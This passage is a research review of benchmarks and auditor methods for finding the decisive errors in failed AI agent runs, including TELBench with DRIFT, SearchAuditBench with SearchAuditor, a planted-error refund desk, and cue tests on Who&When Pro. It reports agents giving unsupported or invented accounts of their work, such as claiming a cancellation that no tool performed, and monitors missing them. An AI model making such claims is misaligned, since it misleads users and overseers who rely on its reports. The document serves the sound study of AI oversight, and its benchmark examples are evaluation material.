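"Missing" fits best, because the log has no search results to support the worker's report. An auditor might choose "weak" instead because the worker mentions titles. With either grade, the claim goes to a specialist auditor, in this case the one for evidence. The other five specialists cover entities, constraints, retrieval, computation and process. The specialist decides whether the weakness did any harm. If the main agent had dropped Peri and found the author another way, the verdict would be insufficient but harmless support. Since the agent relied on the count, the verdict is a harmful unsupported commitment.

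The last stage, the Dependency Tracer, follows the claim through the run. The worker presents it as established in span 3, the main agent adopts it in span 4, and the report repeats it in span 5, so all three spans are errors. Spans 1 and 2 only plan a search, so they stay unmarked. The tracer is conservative by design. It starts from the spans that earlier stages flagged, drops those the specialists clear, and rarely adds new ones.

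DRIFT, run on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek-V3.2, marked exactly these three spans, as the experts had. Many auditors with a plain prompt found no errors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the final answer being correct. But the auditors had no reference answer to compare it with, so they may have trusted the report because it sounded confident.

The verdict also depends on a complete log. DRIFT can't tell whether the worker never searched or the framework failed to record the search. In the second case, the fault lies in the logging, and the agent may have had its evidence.

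### The scores

Each auditor had to list the error spans by number. F1 is an average over runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the earliest span the auditor flags is the earliest one the experts marked. With the plain prompt, the model receives the whole run and returns the error spans in a single call.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT |
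|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 30 percentage points" for both locating errors and first-error accuracy. Only F1 rose that much, by up to 33.0 points. The largest gain in first-error accuracy was 13.4 points, for DeepSeek.

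The plain-prompt scores are low even compared with auditors that don't read the run. An auditor that flagged every span would have an F1 of about 30 if errors made up 17.4% of the spans, as they do in the failed runs of the full collection. Claude and DeepSeek scored lower than that with the plain prompt. Picking one span at random would find the first error at least 8% of the time in runs that average 12 spans. DRIFT is clearly better than both baselines.

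Some of DRIFT's advantage may come from the instructions. The plain prompt tells the model to prefer a "sparse set" of spans and allows it to return none, but an empty list always scores zero because every TELBench run has an error. DRIFT's Support Seeker, by contrast, searches broadly. Wang and colleagues argue that DRIFT does more than flag extra spans, because precision rose along with recall. On the hard runs, for example, GPT-5.4's precision rose from 53.0% to 69.1% and its recall from 23.5% to 35.6%. But if an empty list counts as zero precision, as is common, an auditor can raise its average precision just by returning fewer empty lists. A plain prompt stating that every run contains an error would be a fairer baseline.

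The tracer's prompt is also labelled version 3, so the team revised it at least twice. If the team used TELBench runs to make those revisions, DRIFT's scores are somewhat too high.

### Which parts of DRIFT help, and what they cost

The team added DRIFT's stages one at a time to see where the gains came from. The claim ledger brought the largest improvement. Checking support mainly raised recall, and dependency tracing gave the best balance of precision and recall. The ledger's large effect is plausible because it makes the model connect distant spans before judging any of them. But adding the ledger was also the first change to the plain prompt, which asked for a sparse answer, so any benefit from dropping that request would be counted as part of the ledger's gain.

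The team also ran the models inside Codex and Claude Code, two general agents built for programming, but this more elaborate software didn't reliably improve F1. Claude Sonnet's F1 rose from 21.9 to 29.8 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek's fell from 22.5 to 12.1 in Codex. Larger Qwen models didn't consistently have a better F1 than smaller ones or find the first error more often.

DRIFT uses several calls per run, and the average number of tokens rises accordingly:

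| Model | Plain prompt | Claude Code | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14,307 | 41,036 | 22,643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5,988 | 18,576 | 17,653 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5,649 | 28,106 | 17,812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,182 | 25,072 | 53,043 |

For three of the four models, DRIFT was cheaper than Claude Code and much more accurate. Gemini used more than half of its tokens for internal reasoning but still had the lowest F1 of the four with DRIFT.

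### Why the first error is hard to find

An auditor can recognize that a run has gone wrong without finding the first error. In the snooker run, the experts marked spans 1, 3, 7 and 8. Most auditors without DRIFT flagged mainly span 7, where the agent uses the winner's first year as a professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. An auditor that flags only this span has perfect precision, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40, but gets no credit for the first error. With DRIFT, Claude and DeepSeek found all four spans.

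Across the hard runs, however, DRIFT found the first error only 7.3% to 12.0% of the time. Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because the score requires an exact match with one span and the earliest error is often the easiest to mistake for exploration, like the agent's first mention of the UK Championship final. Giving credit for a neighbouring span, or for any starting point that at least one expert chose, would show how much of the low score is due to ambiguity.

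Somewhat newer models still miss most first errors. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* tested two of them on 33 TELBench runs with the plain prompt, storing the spans as files that the auditor had to open. GPT-5.5 found the first error in six runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in three. After three follow-up messages instructing the auditor to reread the run and open any spans it had skipped, the totals rose to eight and five. When the follow-ups only asked it to reconsider, the totals were seven and three, so the additional reading added one run for GPT-5.5 and two for Claude Opus 4.8. These 33 runs are probably harder than the benchmark as a whole, because their median length is 39,000 tokens, far more than the plain prompt used on an average TELBench run.

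## August 2026: finding and repairing the decisive mistake in a failed run

Liang and colleagues built SearchAuditBench to test whether an auditor can identify the decision that made a run fail and say what the agent should have done instead. A developer repairing a failed run mostly needs these two things, whereas TELBench requires auditors to find every harmful span. Liang and colleagues also built an auditor called SearchAuditor. They passed the auditors' advice to agents that had failed and let them continue, which tests a diagnosis without relying on labels.

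### From 3,500 runs to 1,243

Eight open-weight models worked on questions from five benchmarks, including BrowseComp. Four are large general models, such as Kimi-K2.6, and four are smaller models trained for research, such as Tongyi DeepResearch. All had the same two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. They produced 3,500 runs, of which 3,288 ended with a gradable answer. A language model marked 1,674 of these answers wrong.

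Annotators then discarded 431 of the failed runs. Some had an acceptable answer after all, an ambiguous question or a damaged log. Annotators also left out runs where the decisive evidence never reached the agent through no fault of its own, and runs with several independent errors of similar weight. Each of the remaining 1,243 runs has a single critical step that a reader can identify from the log. Real failures are less clear-cut, so auditors would probably do worse on an unfiltered set.

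Each run's label has a critical step, a root cause and a repair. Because the exact step is often debatable, the annotator also marks a tolerance window of neighbouring messages that are equally defensible choices. The window averages 4.3 messages, or about two decisions. The repair comes with three to five requirements that any other repair must meet to pass.

In one published example, a BrowseComp question describes someone who studied economics, was mocked online as ugly and began dating their spouse at 22. An early search returned a crossword-solver page that mentioned a South Sudanese economist. Kimi-K2.6 adopted this description, searched for South Sudanese economists and eventually answered "Ajak". The right answer was "Chikwe". The critical step is the agent's second decision, when it adopted the crossword page's description, and the run continued for another 32 messages. The annotator's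 repair is to return to that step, ignore crossword and spam pages, and search credible news sources for the distinctive details.

### Six root causes

The examples below are variations on the failed Norvale run, in which the agent answers 121 km instead of 212. The position column shows how far into the run the critical step falls, from 0% at the first message to 100% at the last.

| Root cause | Example | Share of runs | Median position |
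|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | The agent finds both 121 and 212 but settles on 121 without comparing them | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | The agent never looks for an official figure | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | The agent sees that 121 km is the length in 2019 but reports it for 2024 | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | The agent takes 121 from the blog's snippet without opening the page | 16.5% | 59% |
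| Entity-relation misbinding | The agent takes the length of the footpaths for that of the cycle paths | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | The agent guesses 121 | 3.0% | 100% |

Annotators assign a cause according to what had happened to the decisive evidence by the critical step. If the agent never looked for it, the cause is a search coverage gap. If the agent found a relevant source but didn't check it, the cause is unverified source reliance. Candidate mismanagement means the agent found possible answers but compared, dropped or updated them badly. Constraint neglect applies only if the agent ignored or explained away a visible conflict with the question, and misbinding only if it attached a relevant fact to the wrong thing. Annotators use "unsupported answer" only when none of the other five fits.

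Reporting the 2019 figure for 2024 could therefore have three causes. It is constraint neglect if the agent saw the date, a coverage gap if it never looked for one, and misbinding if it mistook an article's publication date for the date of the figure. Annotators have to choose one cause per run, the earliest and most direct. The original failed Norvale run counts as unverified source reliance, but someone could reasonably argue for a coverage gap, since the agent never opened the annual report.

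The team started with a finer set of labels and merged those that overlapped. Candidate mismanagement combines four of the original labels: committing too early, rejecting a good candidate, failing to update and failing to reach a decision. It tops the table partly because of that merger.

### What the auditor knows

The auditor receives the question, the wrong answer and the full log. It is told that the run failed, but it doesn't get the right answer and can't search the web. This gives every auditor the same evidence and prevents auditors from looking up the right answer and reasoning backwards.

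Knowing that the run failed makes the task much easier than an ordinary audit. About half of the gradable runs in the original pool were wrong, so an auditor without this information would first have to decide whether the run failed, at nearly even odds. On SearchAuditBench, the auditor can assume that the final answer is wrong and trace it back to its origin. It can also rule out "no error" as a verdict, and it can't raise a false alarm on a sound run because the benchmark contains none.

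The auditor still has to choose among many mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks and found an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't critical.

### How reliable are the labels?

Each run had one annotator, a member of the research team. Claude Opus 4.6 first read each log and the right answer, then proposed suspect regions and causes, which the annotator could change or reject. Liang and colleagues chose a model they were not testing as an auditor, but they did test Claude Opus 4.8, which is from the same family and might share some of its predecessor's preferences. Any advantage this gave Opus 4.8 was not enough to raise its score above GPT-5.5's.

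The appendix gives agreement figures only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that grades repairs. It agreed with a person on 91.6% of 872 individual requirements (kappa 0.71) and 82.5% of 200 whole repairs (kappa 0.65).

Results from other datasets suggest that annotators' agreement on the decisive step could range from mediocre to excellent. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs. Their multi-annotator kappa was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 29 GAIA runs in Who&When and judged the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. If SearchAuditBench also has many uncertain labels, some of the auditors' apparent mistakes may be defensible alternatives, although the tolerance window should already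 count those closest to the labeled step as correct.

### Three readings and an adjudicator

SearchAuditor has the same model read the log three times with different instructions. Each reading proposes a critical step, a cause and a reason.

- **The holistic reading** diagnoses the run without a prescribed method.
- **The backward reading** splits the question into conditions and marks each as supported, violated or unverified. For every condition that fails, it looks for the earliest decision where the agent mishandled it.
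- **The forward reading** sketches what a competent search would do, then goes through the decisions in order. It stops at the first one that puts the agent on a path to failure.

In the failed Norvale run, an auditor using the holistic reading might label step 6 as the mistake, because the wrong number is most visible there. With the backward reading, the auditor would find that no opened page supports 121 km and trace the figure to step 3. With the forward reading, it would probably also choose step 3, since a competent agent would have opened the annual report at that point.

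An adjudicator then decides the step and the cause. It receives the three reports, a summary of their disagreements, an outline of all the agent's decisions, the full log, and log excerpts around each proposed step. It must cite messages that support its verdict, and it can side with a minority or choose a step that nobody proposed. If the evidence supports several proposals, it prefers the earliest. This rule counters a tendency to blame the step where the agent states its mistake most clearly rather than the step where the agent first made it.

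Finally, the model writes a repair of two to four instructions. For Norvale, the instructions might be to reject 121 km unless an official source confirms it, open the annual report listed in the first search, and check the date of the total. The repair may name a wrong answer to reject but must not reveal the right one.

### Results on the benchmark

Liang and colleagues compared SearchAuditor with the three search procedures from Who&When and with AgentRx. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, AgentRx derives checkable rules from an agent's tool descriptions and policies, then logs every violation as evidence for a verdict. A full pass requires a step inside the tolerance window, the right cause and a repair that meets every requirement. The results are for GPT-5.5, and the last column comes from a sample of 100 runs.

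| Auditor | Exact step | Step in window | Cause | Full pass | Input tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.29% | 51.89% | 51.97% | 26.55% | 69,000 |
| Step by step | 31.30% | 45.53% | 46.90% | 21.48% | 859,000 |
| Binary search | 39.02% | 51.33% | 46.66% | 24.46% | 203,000 |
| AgentRx | 36.85% | 51.01% | 50.93% | 17.70% | 80,000 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.89% | 58.73% | 54.79% | 32.26% | 276,000 |

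All five auditors do much better than simple guesses. Always naming the final answer would find the exact step in 16.9% of runs, and always choosing candidate mismanagement would get the cause right in 27.2%. SearchAuditor leads on every measure, but it reads four times as much text as the single-call auditor that came second on full passes. SearchAuditor's full-pass rate was 24.62% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.91% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

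Diagnosis is the main obstacle. SearchAuditor correctly identified both the step and the cause in 38.05% of runs, and 84.78% of the repairs for those runs passed. The grader may pass slightly too many repairs, because in the validation sample a person rejected 14% of the repairs it had passed and accepted 21% of those it had failed. Correcting for those error rates would put SearchAuditor's full-pass rate at about 29%.

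SearchAuditor's lead may also come partly from its prompts, which closely follow the annotators' rules for choosing the critical step. On Who&When's long runs, Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidance. Liang and colleagues publish SearchAuditor's prompts but not the baselines', so readers can't tell whether the baselines had equally good instructions.

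The team then changed parts of SearchAuditor and tested each version with GPT-5.5 on 300 runs:

| Version | Exact step | Full pass |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.00% | 31.67% |
| Holistic reading instead of the backward one | 47.67% | 27.67% |
| Holistic reading instead of the forward one | 45.00% | 24.67% |
| Three holistic readings | 46.00% | 27.33% |
| Vote instead of an adjudicator | 44.33% | 25.33% |
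| No outline or excerpts for the adjudicator | 44.67% | 27.00% |

Replacing the adjudicator with a fixed voting rule led to 14 fewer exact steps and 19 fewer full passes. That makes sense if several readings tend to point to the same visible symptom, because a vote would then select that symptom instead of the decisive mistake. The smaller differences are less trustworthy. Replacing only the forward reading led to eight fewer full passes than replacing both specialized readings, which is hard to explain except by chance.

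### Letting the agent try again

Acting on a diagnosis and seeing whether the agent then succeeds is a more direct test than comparing the diagnosis with an annotator's label, since a match doesn't prove it right. Liang and colleagues ran this test with two agents on LiveBrowseComp, whose questions depend on recent facts that models are unlikely to remember. GPT-5.5 audited every failed run that had a gradable answer, 213 from Kimi-K2.6 and 300 from Quest-35B, a smaller research model. The agent then resumed from the step GPT-5.5 had judged critical, with the earlier log intact and the repair added as a user message.

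They compared this with a plain retry, in which the agent started again from the question. In another control, the agent resumed from the step SearchAuditor identified but received only a generic hint to reconsider its approach.

| Intervention | Kimi-K2.6, fixed runs | Quest-35B, fixed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 20 (9.39%) | 15 (5.00%) |
| Generic hint | 12 (5.63%) | 14 (4.67%) |
| All-at-once repair | 9 (4.23%) | 11 (3.67%) |
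| AgentRx repair | 13 (6.10%) | 16 (5.33%) |
| SearchAuditor repair | 37 (17.37%) | 31 (10.33%) |

SearchAuditor fixed about twice as many runs as a plain retry and raised Kimi-K2.6's overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. The other two audits did worse than a retry for Kimi-K2.6. For Quest-35B, only AgentRx of those two did better than a retry, by one run.

### Why a wrong diagnosis can cost more than none

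Liang and colleagues point out that a resumed agent inherits the part of the run that led to the failure. Suppose an auditor blames step 5 of the failed Norvale run and recommends a better search for news stories, when the real mistake was at step 3. The agent resumes with 121 km already in its log and a recommendation that directs it away from that mistake. An agent that starts over without that figure might open the annual report straight away.

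Bad guidance can also harm other agents, as two experiments show. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that wordy summaries of an abandoned run anchored coding agents to their earlier thinking, so its restart method passes on the edited code without the summary. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues stored lessons from failed runs in small add-ons to a model's weights. Loading a lesson that didn't match the task gave worse results than loading none.

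Resuming sometimes works better than restarting, though. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer with mouse and keyboard. Returning it to the state just before its error worked better than a full restart, especially when it had only a few attempts. The difference is probably that a restart in such a task discards real progress, such as having opened the right file, whereas much of what an agent keeps in web research is its own interpretation of what it has read.

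### What the repair test proves

The generic hint used the same steps as SearchAuditor but fixed only 12 of Kimi-K2.6's runs instead of 37, so the content of the repair clearly matters. It is less certain that SearchAuditor's repairs worked better because its diagnoses were right. On SearchAuditBench, the all-at-once auditor got the step and cause right in 32.90% of runs, only five percentage points fewer than SearchAuditor, but its repairs fixed a quarter as many of Kimi-K2.6's runs, which the small difference in accuracy can't easily explain. AgentRx had a lower full-pass rate than the all-at-once auditor but fixed more runs.

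SearchAuditor's instructions for writing repairs may explain more of it. They require exact search terms, sources and conditions to check, which could help an agent even if the auditor picked the wrong step. They also encourage the auditor to name the wrong answer as one to reject, which tells the agent that its answer was wrong. A plain retry doesn't. It would help to add two controls, a fresh start with the same repair and a fresh start with only the wrong answer ruled out. Qi and colleagues tried something close to the first. They turned each diagnosis into advice for a complete rerun, and success rose by 10.8% on average.

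In December 2025, Ma and colleagues had tried to distinguish wrong diagnoses from chance failures. They split each failed run wherever the agent made a new plan. In each part, they edited a plan or instruction and ran the agent three times from there. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two attempts succeeded, and as refuted if the agent followed the new instruction in at least two attempts but made little progress. In one refuted case, the auditor had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file that it had already opened.

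Of 99 diagnoses on the GAIA questions from Who&When, 16 were validated, 5 partly validated and 21 refuted. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't carry out the instruction. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis. A successful repair is also ambiguous unless it is compared with a plain retry, since Kimi-K2.6 fixed 9% of its failures without a diagnosis.

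*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measures the effect of each step more directly. Let V(h_t) be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t, the history after step t. The loss at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). If the Norvale agent had a 60% chance of success before step 3 and 10% after it, the loss at step 3 would be 50 percentage points. Estimating these chances for 47 failed runs by a coding agent took an average of 331 continuations per run. Four model auditors had marked 95 different steps in these runs as first mistakes, but 64 of them showed no loss.

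Some of the 64 labels could still be right, because the measure depends on the agent's habits. If the Norvale agent trusted the blog every time it reached step 3, its chance of success would be just as low before the step as after it. The step would still be critical under Liang and colleagues' definition, which assumes a competent continuation. But such a label doesn't help decide where to restart. Restarting at the measured best point would have raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the steps the auditors labeled would have lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

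The auditors did worse partly because they also flagged successful runs, which a restart can ruin. Liang and colleagues' test avoids this problem by repairing only runs already known to be wrong. Kimi-K2.6 answered 114 LiveBrowseComp questions correctly. If a developer couldn't tell which runs had failed and repaired every run, ruining a third of those correct answers would cancel all 37 fixes.

### What the failed runs show about search agents

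Only 22.8% of the failures in SearchAuditBench began with a search coverage gap. In 25.0% of all failed runs, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text, and in 83% of those it had appeared by the critical step. Liang and colleagues conclude that using evidence is a bigger problem than finding it.

The labels support this description of how failures start, but the conclusion goes too far. In the other 75.0% of runs, the exact answer never appeared in the retrieved text, so most of these agents would probably have needed to search more even after correcting their first mistake. Word-for-word matching may miss paraphrases, and it can count a name or number that appears for an unrelated reason. The answer appeared in 12.4% of the coverage-gap failures, although by definition those agents never looked for or examined the decisive evidence. The annotators also discarded runs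 in which the search tool failed, which removed some retrieval problems from the count.

Agents also keep working long after the decisive mistake. On average, they made another 16.7 tool calls after it and generated 47.1% of all their tokens. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a median of 48 further steps after the root error in *LongRCA Bench*, which covers 1,140 failed runs from five sources. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely notice their first mistake.

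Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor working during the run could save much of this effort. The possible saving is large, but 47.1% is close to the 50% that would follow the critical step on average if it fell at a random point in the run. It is also an upper limit, because to save all of it an auditor would have to recognize the mistake immediately, without knowing how the run would end, and never stop a run that would have succeeded. SearchAuditor found the exact step less than half the time, even with the complete log of a run it knew had failed.

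More searching seems to change the kinds of failure. Agents with few tool calls had coverage gaps in 29% to 33% of their failed runs, compared with 16% to 19% for those that searched most. Across the eight agents, the correlation between the median number of calls and the share of coverage gaps was −0.88. Liang and colleagues describe this as failures moving downstream instead of disappearing, but the shares would also shift this way if some failures had disappeared. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 questions, 20 of them because of coverage gaps. If more searching prevents 12 of those 20 failures, coverage gaps fall from 33% to 17% of the total and every other cause takes up a larger share, even though the agent makes no new mistakes.

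## September and October 2026: whether a high auditor score shows real detection

SearchAuditBench contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor would flag a sound one. Benchmarks with planted errors have a different weakness, since an auditor might do well by recognizing traces of the planting. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined these problems, but neither was designed to test auditors of web research. Mohammadi used runs from a simulated customer-support desk. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, analyzed three benchmarks that mostly cover other work, such as coding, mathematics and text games, though some runs include short web searches.

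### A support desk with known errors

Mohammadi's agent handles refund requests under a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, either refund the authorized amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The clean runs follow a fixed script instead of a language model's decisions, so they contain no mistakes. A program plants an error by making one change to a clean run and replaying it, so the tools return genuine results for the altered calls. The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system might. An agent can therefore break the procedure and still refund the right amount.

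The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 with a planted error, 50 of each type. Two of the auditors used the same model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One saw only the request and the agent's reply and had to judge the reply. The other saw every step and was told to check each one against the procedure. The table gives each auditor's recall, with paired discrimination in parentheses.

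| Planted error | Reply changes? | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
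| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The paired figures cover 251 of the 300 faulty runs, because the test set lacked the clean parents of the other 49.

### Recall without detection

The reply-only auditor can't detect the first four types of error, and a short proof shows why. Let v(τ) be the part of run τ that the auditor reads, in this case the request and the reply, and let τ₀ be the clean parent. If the error leaves the reply unchanged, v(τ) = v(τ₀). The auditor reads the same text both times, so it must have the same chance of raising a flag:

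P(flag | v(τ)) − P(flag | v(τ₀)) = 0

Paired discrimination averages this difference over all pairs, so its expected value is zero no matter how capable the model is. In Mohammadi's main test, the auditor gave identical verdicts in all 151 such pairs. The proof applies only if the auditor has no other information. An auditor with access to the shop's payment records might well notice a wrong refund.

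The recall of 34% to 76% therefore reflects only how often this auditor flags replies of the same kind. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases where the customer had already been refunded, and none of the other 50. The program can plant an unchecked or excessive refund only where a refund is due, and the auditor tends to flag those replies anyway. The first two types of error can occur in any type of case, so their recall is lower.

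In October, Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. A developer who tracked only recall would have thought the auditor had become much worse, even though it had never been able to detect these errors.

The reply-only auditor's flag rate overstates how well it detects errors, even when harmful errors are scored separately from harmless ones. It flagged 84% of the errors that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of the others, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. All of that discrimination came from the two types of error that change the reply.

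An auditor that saw only the question about Norvale and the answer "212 km" would be in the same position. A long research report reveals more because it cites its sources.

### What checking every step missed

The auditor that checked every step flagged all 200 errors of the first four types and none of the 100 clean runs. It had different evidence and different instructions from the reply-only auditor, so Mohammadi tested every combination of the two. When the model was given only the reply, telling it to check each step made no difference to its detection of these errors. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, paired discrimination was 0.69. It caught every unchecked or excessive refund, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tool calls. The auditor therefore needed access to the steps, and the instruction to check them helped it catch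 the less obvious errors.

The same auditor caught only 18% of the invented promises, even though its prompt required the agent's reply to assert only what the tool results support. In one run, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but no tool result mentions a cancellation. The auditor approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the auditor mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. A majority vote of three attempts didn't help, because the attempts mostly missed the same promises.

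This weakness could matter a great deal for research agents, whose reports consist largely of factual claims. An auditor can examine every step and still miss an unsupported sentence at the end, which is a reason to check the claims separately, as Zhan and colleagues do. The evidence is limited, though, because Mohammadi used only four invented sentences. The auditor caught one of them, about a €10 voucher, all eight times, and caught the other three once in 42 runs. The model also dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

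### An auditor that flags everything

Mohammadi also gave the step-checking prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99% and its F1 was 0.85, higher than the reply-only auditor's 0.71, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

Surprisingly, this model located errors well, naming the exact step in 74% of the 300 faulty runs, compared with 72% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A benchmark that contained only these runs and scored only the step would have ranked it above the step checker that raised no false alarms. The same could happen on TELBench or SearchAuditBench.

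Part of the smaller model's lead comes from a labelling rule. When an agent stops too early, the reference label is the last step it took, so an auditor that named the missing next step got no credit. With early stops excluded, the larger model leads by 84% to 78%. That gap is still small, given that the larger model raised no false alarms on the clean runs and the smaller one flagged them all.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

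Three quarters of Mohammadi's test runs contain an error, which makes precision look high. The reply-only auditor flagged 184 faulty runs and 33 clean ones, for a precision of 0.85. Now suppose a company applies it to 10,000 runs, of which 5% contain an error:

- With a recall of 0.613, it flags about 307 of the 500 faulty runs.
- With a false-alarm rate of 0.33, it flags 3,135 of the 9,500 clean runs.
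- Its precision is 307 / (307 + 3,135), or about 0.09.

A reviewer would have to read about eleven flagged runs to find one with an error, compared with twenty runs picked at random. The auditor therefore cuts the reading needed to find each error by less than half, and it misses almost 40% of the errors.

The step checker raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of runs contained errors, its precision would be about 0.55. It would take roughly 740 clean runs without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 0.5%, where precision would be about 0.90.

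Errors are much more common in research runs than in the 5% example. Wang and colleagues' experts found at least one in 67.7% of the runs they labelled. At that rate, the reply-only auditor's precision would be 0.80, but an auditor that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.68. The 5% example is closer to rare incidents, such as copied benchmark answers, or to single spans in successful runs. In the same study, 6.3% of those spans contained an error.

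### When the agent makes its own mistakes

Mohammadi also ran the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent on 60 requests. His automatic checks found a fault in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step checker flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops planted in the same version of the test. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. Planted early stops are easier to recognize because they always end with a holding message.

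The reply-only auditor flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs. Of the 47 runs that had passed the automatic checks, it flagged 18 and the step checker flagged 4. The flag rate on faulty runs exceeded the rate on passing runs by 46 percentage points for the reply-only auditor and 38 for the step checker, so the step checker's large advantage on planted errors did not appear here. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two, and the automatic checks can't detect wrong tool calls or invented promises. The same model served as both agent and auditor.

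The automatic checks give another reason for caution about planted errors. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that requires the exact sequence of tool calls in the script behind the clean runs, so it caught all 50 wrong tool calls with no false alarms on the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that had passed the other checks, usually because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

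### Four tests for cues

Xu and Gao looked for similar shortcuts in benchmarks for identifying which step or agent made a run fail. They define a "cue" as any feature that predicts the label from only part of the run. The repeated query in the Norvale run is a mistake only because the agent had already sent it, so finding the error should require comparing steps 2 and 4. If a program can identify the error from the text of step 4 alone, a high score doesn't prove that an auditor compared the two steps.

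They propose four tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Gives a simple predictor only part of the run, such as one step's text or the step numbers | Whether a cue exists |
| Cue following | Moves or rewords the cue but leaves the error in place | Whether the auditor relies on the cue |
| Residual accuracy | Scores the auditor on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong | Whether the auditor finds errors that the cue misses |
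| Aggregation | Recalculates the scores with a different mix of errors or a different measure | Whether the ranking depends on how the benchmark was built |

Residual accuracy can be misleading without a count of the errors that the baseline catches and the auditor misses. On 168 runs by an agent that searches video clips, always guessing the last step missed 45 errors. GPT-4.1 found 27 of those, a residual accuracy of 60%, but missed 39 errors that the guess got right. Its overall accuracy was therefore 7.1 points lower than the guess's: (27 − 39) / 168.

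The audit covers three benchmarks. The first is *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the larger successor to Who&When. Its builders replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, cause an error there and let the agent continue. They keep only the runs that then fail. The dataset card, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 types of error, from invented facts to poor delegation. The second, AFTraj-2K, comes from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and combines planted errors with natural failures. The third, Aegis, tests whether an auditor can identify which agents in a multi-agent conversation were at fault.

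### One step gives the error away

Xu and Gao first tested a classifier that scores each step from its own words and word pairs alone and picks the step with the highest score. They trained it on some tasks and tested it on others. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it found the planted error in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, which does household chores in a text game. GPT-4.1, given the whole runs, found 58.8% of these errors. On 3,276 runs by smolagents, a general agent system, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors. These are the only two text systems in Who&When Pro that record reasoning at each step.

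Some of the planted reasoning is unnatural. At one error step, the agent's entire reasoning is "Repetitive loop: repeating 'go to drawer 1' 3 times", which reads like a label for the mistake. Deleting such stock phrases made little difference, since the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors in ALFAgent's runs by relying on common words such as "already", "keeps" and "now". Other planted steps are more natural but state the mistake openly. For example, an agent that has to put a phone in a desk argues that a CD will do. Xu and Gao can't tell how much the classifier reacts to openly stated mistakes and how much to traces of the planting. In either case, an auditor could get a perfect score on ALFAgent's runs without comparing any steps.

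The smolagents result is the more relevant one for research agents. *ReCast* counts 1,641 runs in Who&When Pro's "Deep Search" category. Many of them probably come from smolagents, because Magentic-One, another system in the benchmark that can browse the web, supplied only 811 runs in total. Xu and Gao don't report accuracy for this category, and its runs average 5.6 steps, far fewer than those in SearchAuditBench.

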